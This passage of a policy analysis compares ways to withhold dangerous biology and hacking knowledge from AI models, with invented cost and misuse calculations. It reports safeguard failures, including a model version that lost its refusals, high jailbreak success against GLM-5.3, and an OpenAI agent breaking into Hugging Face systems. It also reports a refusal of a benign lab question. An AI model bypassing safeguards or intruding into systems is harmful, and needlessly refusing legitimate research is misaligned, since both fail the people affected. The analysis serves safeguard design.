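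Changing one person's access is quick in every design, though vetting that person takes far longer. The designs differ more in how fast the provider can correct the restriction itself, because a provider can adjust safeguards much faster than it can retrain a filtered model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November, presumably because Anthropic adjusted its safeguards.

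Shared weights do worst when the outer safeguards fail, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model with its biology classifiers off. The model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, excluding questions it refused, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The only remaining barrier was its refusal training, which hardly worked in the first version. When asked for help getting DNA orders past safety screening, that version refused 2.1% of the time, although earlier OpenAI models had always refused.

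SecureBio reported this to OpenAI and about a week later received a version that refused every time. The repair was fast, but the incident shows that a layer of protection can be lost unintentionally between model versions. The versions with classifiers on had refused throughout. A filtered model would depend less on both its own refusals and the classifiers.

The same difference explains the privacy column. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days because any user might get past the classifiers. If the public model contained less dangerous knowledge, a provider could probably monitor the public less closely and keep detailed logs only for vetted accounts.

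### Eight profiles from three domains

Suppose a provider wants to control virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics separately. Each can be on or off, so there are 2³ = 8 capability profiles. Roland and colleagues write the general formula as 2^(N−1), where N counts the general training data as well as the sensitive domains. To offer all eight profiles, the provider needs eight training runs with filtering but only one with modules.

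To put money on this, assume that a full training run costs $500 million, which is an invented figure.

| Method | All 8 profiles | 4 profiles: public, plus one per domain | 2 profiles: public and complete | Models to serve for 8 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 8 |
| Filtered base, then a retrained copy per profile | $500 million plus further training | $500 million plus further training | $500 million plus further training | 8 |
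| Filtered base with adapters | About $500 million | About $500 million | About $500 million | 1 |
| Modules | About $500 million | About $500 million | About $500 million | 1 |
| Shared weights | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | 1 |

Few providers would want all eight models, since hardly anyone, for example, needs both virology and nuclear physics but must be kept away from hacking. A provider that trains only a filtered public model and a complete professional one pays for a single extra training run. That run is still expensive, and it uses chips that could have been training the next model.

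Modules make the model somewhat larger. The provider would also have to test every profile it offered, even if they all came from one training run, because a module that is safe alone might help with something dangerous when combined with another.

Adapters seem equally cheap if each customer needs only one domain. Adapters for different domains interfere with one another when used together, so the provider might have to train one for every combination of domains, or seven for three domains.

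### A deployment with too few users

A separate model takes up memory on a minimum number of chips, even when nobody is using it. Roland and colleagues mention sparse use as a drawback of making separate copies.

All the inputs here are invented. One copy of the model needs 16 chips at $3 an hour each, which costs about $420,000 a year in total. It can handle 200 requests at once, and each request takes 30 seconds. Each vetted user sends 20 requests a day.

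| Vetted users on the deployment | Requests in progress, on average | Share of capacity in use | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 35% | $0.006 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 3.5% | $0.06 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.35% | $0.58 |

A request from the smallest group costs nearly 300 times the $0.002 it would cost on a copy that was always full. Even the largest group would leave capacity unused. If all 10,000 people worked the same eight hours, about 208 requests would be in progress at once, so the provider would need a second copy during the day, and both would sit idle at night. With shared weights, modules or adapters, most of this waste disappears because the professionals' requests can run on the same machines as everyone else's.

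But $420,000 a year is far less than a training run costs. Even if a real service needed ten copies for reliability, it would still be affordable. Underuse is therefore a weak reason not to run a deployment for a whole profession, though it does justify not running one for every combination of domains. This fits OpenAI's choice of one specialised model for security and another for biology.

### Two routes to the same knowledge

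Someone who wants dangerous help from a hosted model can get past the public safeguards or misuse a vetted account. The expected number of people who succeed in a year is

H = A·b·k + V·r

Here A is the number of public users looking for dangerous help, and b is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards. The factor k is the share of those bypasses that yield useful dangerous knowledge. V is the number of vetted accounts, and r is the yearly rate at which someone steals or misuses one.

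The starting values are again invented. There are 100 million public accounts, and one in a million belongs to someone looking for dangerous help, so A = 100. The safeguards fail against 10% of those 100 accounts, and the public model has all the dangerous knowledge, so k = 1. There are 10,000 vetted accounts, and one in 1,000 is misused each year.

| Case | What changes | Through public accounts | Through vetted accounts | Total |
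|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Better classifiers | b = 5% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| A new jailbreak spreads | b = 50% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Suppression | k = 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Suppression, and a new jailbreak spreads | k = 0.1, b = 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Better vetting and account security | r = 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Careless vetting | r = 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
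| Suppression with careless vetting | k = 0.1, r = 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Suppression and better vetting | k = 0.1, r = 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppression changes only k, which affects only public accounts, because vetted users get the knowledge back. Better vetting changes only r. Perfect suppression would still leave ten cases a year through vetted accounts, and perfect vetting would still leave ten through public accounts.

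Suppression helps most when the other safeguards are failing. It prevents nine cases in an ordinary year and 45 in a year when a jailbreak spreads. At the starting values, a vetted account is 10,000 times as likely as a public one to be the source of a case. This justifies requiring physical security keys and registered network addresses for professionals, even though they would be excessive for the public.

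The two routes aren't really independent, because attackers who get nothing from the public model have more reason to buy a stolen login. If three of the nine people stopped by suppression did that, the total would be 14 instead of 11. The formula also counts every success equally, although a dishonest virologist with a laboratory is probably more dangerous than a stranger with a jailbreak. It also leaves out theft of the complete weights, which would bypass both controls.

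Suppression can reduce both risks only if the provider withholds some knowledge from everyone, including vetted users. BioTIER's most dangerous set of questions is meant for this. The approach works only for knowledge that almost no professional needs.

### How long before open models catch up

An attacker who fails with both kinds of account can wait for an open-weight model of the same ability. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

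Other measurements are roughly consistent with this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven behind on long simulated attacks against a company network. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models, so their real lag may be a little shorter. However, *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of the open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests.

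The lag also varies between models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest American closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, was also much weaker than the newest closed models.

How defenders use a head start matters as much as its length. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's partners used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic has an obvious interest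 in showing that its restricted release worked and that a competitor's open release is dangerous, but the number of vulnerabilities is large enough to matter anyway.

By Epoch AI's measure, defenders may have had longer than that. Six to seven months before August is January or February, so GLM-5.3 apparently still trailed Mythos Preview when it came out. It was closer on individual tests. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5%, but trailed both at developing exploits. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also did some gating, withholding the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

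Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until users install the fix. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it shipped them to users. This worked for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Some of the months gained by gating are therefore wasted if software companies are slow to ship updates.

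Uren (2026) takes the view stated in his title, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He has a point, because gating can restrict any one level of ability only until an open model reaches it. In the invented example, suppression and better vetting together prevented 18 cases a year. If an equally good open model appeared after six months and everyone these measures had stopped switched to it, they would prevent only nine that year. But by then the provider would probably have a stronger model to restrict. As long as open models remain about six months behind, vetted defenders can keep that lead over attackers who depend on them.

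Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for biology. SecureBio wrote that closed models were around four months ahead, but this appears to be Epoch AI's May estimate for general ability. AISI warns that its hacking results can't be applied to other subjects. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones.

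*BioStudyBench* (2026) compares open and closed models on 25 tasks from recent biomedical studies, which are closer to ordinary research than to misuse. With data and tools, the open model GLM-5.3 passed 81% of the tasks and the best closed models passed about 95%. A reasonable guess is that open models are a few months behind closed ones in biology, but the evidence is poor, and there is no sound way to convert the gap in scores into months.

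A delay of a few months is probably also less useful in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and produce. Gating biological knowledge would mostly delay the danger without giving defenders enough time to remove it.

Open models give professionals a way round the restrictions too. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about a laboratory method that breaks up human cells in patient samples to make a pathogen's DNA easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. A colleague who is an expert in the method gave 85% to the best answers from two open-weight models and 75% to the older Opus 5. This was only one question, graded by the person who wrote it, but finding an alternative that worked cost less than five dollars. Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2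 to defend itself against the OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. A strict provider may therefore lose honest customers before it stops many attackers.

### Security research: shared weights

For security research, the evidence favours shared weights with different safeguards for vetted users. Hacking overlaps so much with programming that suppression hasn't worked well, as Moonshot's drop of nine and a half points suggests. Defenders are also a large and varied group. An extra training run would protect the public for only about half a year before an open model caught up. With shared weights, a provider can change its safeguards in weeks, and defenders get the newest model immediately.

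Turning off the filters for vetted users works only if the model then completes their requests. With the filters off, OpenAI's general model completed just 2% of advanced requests, which gave OpenAI a reason to train a variant that completed 95%. Further training costs much less than a new pretraining run, and serving one variant to the whole profession is affordable. But OpenAI's general model is now nearly as skilled as the variant, so training it to refuse vetted users less often might be enough.

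A filter or module that removed exploit writing while leaving debugging and patching intact would reverse this choice. GRAM doesn't do this yet, since it still predicted cybersecurity papers fairly well with its cybersecurity module off. Theft of a leading model's weights, or a jailbreak that the provider couldn't fix within weeks, would also make the case for suppression much stronger.

### Biology: a restricted public model and a complete one

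Biology is better suited to suppression. Few professionals need the most dangerous knowledge, most of them are backed by an institution, and the worst misuse could kill a very large number of people. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering training data also left general ability almost intact. The evidence therefore favours leaving a narrow set of dangerous subjects out of the public model and giving vetted laboratories a model that includes them.

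Recent research makes it more plausible that missing knowledge would hold an attacker back. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether chatbots could help novices with laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models in 2026 gave much more accurate advice, which removes an obstacle that suppression might restore.

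Training two separate models is the safest choice on present evidence, but it requires an extra training run. Modules and adapters would be cheaper, though nobody has shown that either can hold everything a large model would learn about virology.

Giving a filtered model access to restricted documents would be the cheapest way to restore some of what it lost. In *BioStudyBench*, access to data and tools raised pass rates by 32 to 55 percentage points, which offers some encouragement. Five of the models passed between 24% and 27% of the tasks from memory, but between 56% and 81% with data. The ability to work with new material evidently matters a great deal and varies separately from what a model remembers. A filtered model might gain less, because the models tested had all kept their background in biology. The benchmark's developers also caution that the models may not have derived every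 correct answer independently.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to restrict its leading model this way. Staying with shared weights would be justified if a large filtered model could infer the missing virology, or if filtering hindered unvetted biologists' work too much. It would also be justified if tests showed that open-weight models were only weeks behind in dangerous biology, because a second training run costing half a billion dollars would then add very little protection.

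### Medicine: no vetting for clinical knowledge

For medicine, the best choice is shared weights, with clinical knowledge open to everyone and a narrow classifier for research-level requests. At the starting rate in the failure calculation, five million verified clinicians would produce 5,000 cases a year, so licence checks would be a poor way to release anything dangerous.

The choice depends on whether the classifier catches research-level requests that attackers disguise as questions about patients. If testing showed that many of these requests got through, removing the research-level knowledge from the public model would be better than checking medical licences. The provider would first need to confirm that the filtered model could still help with realistic clinical work, including treating infections and poisonings.
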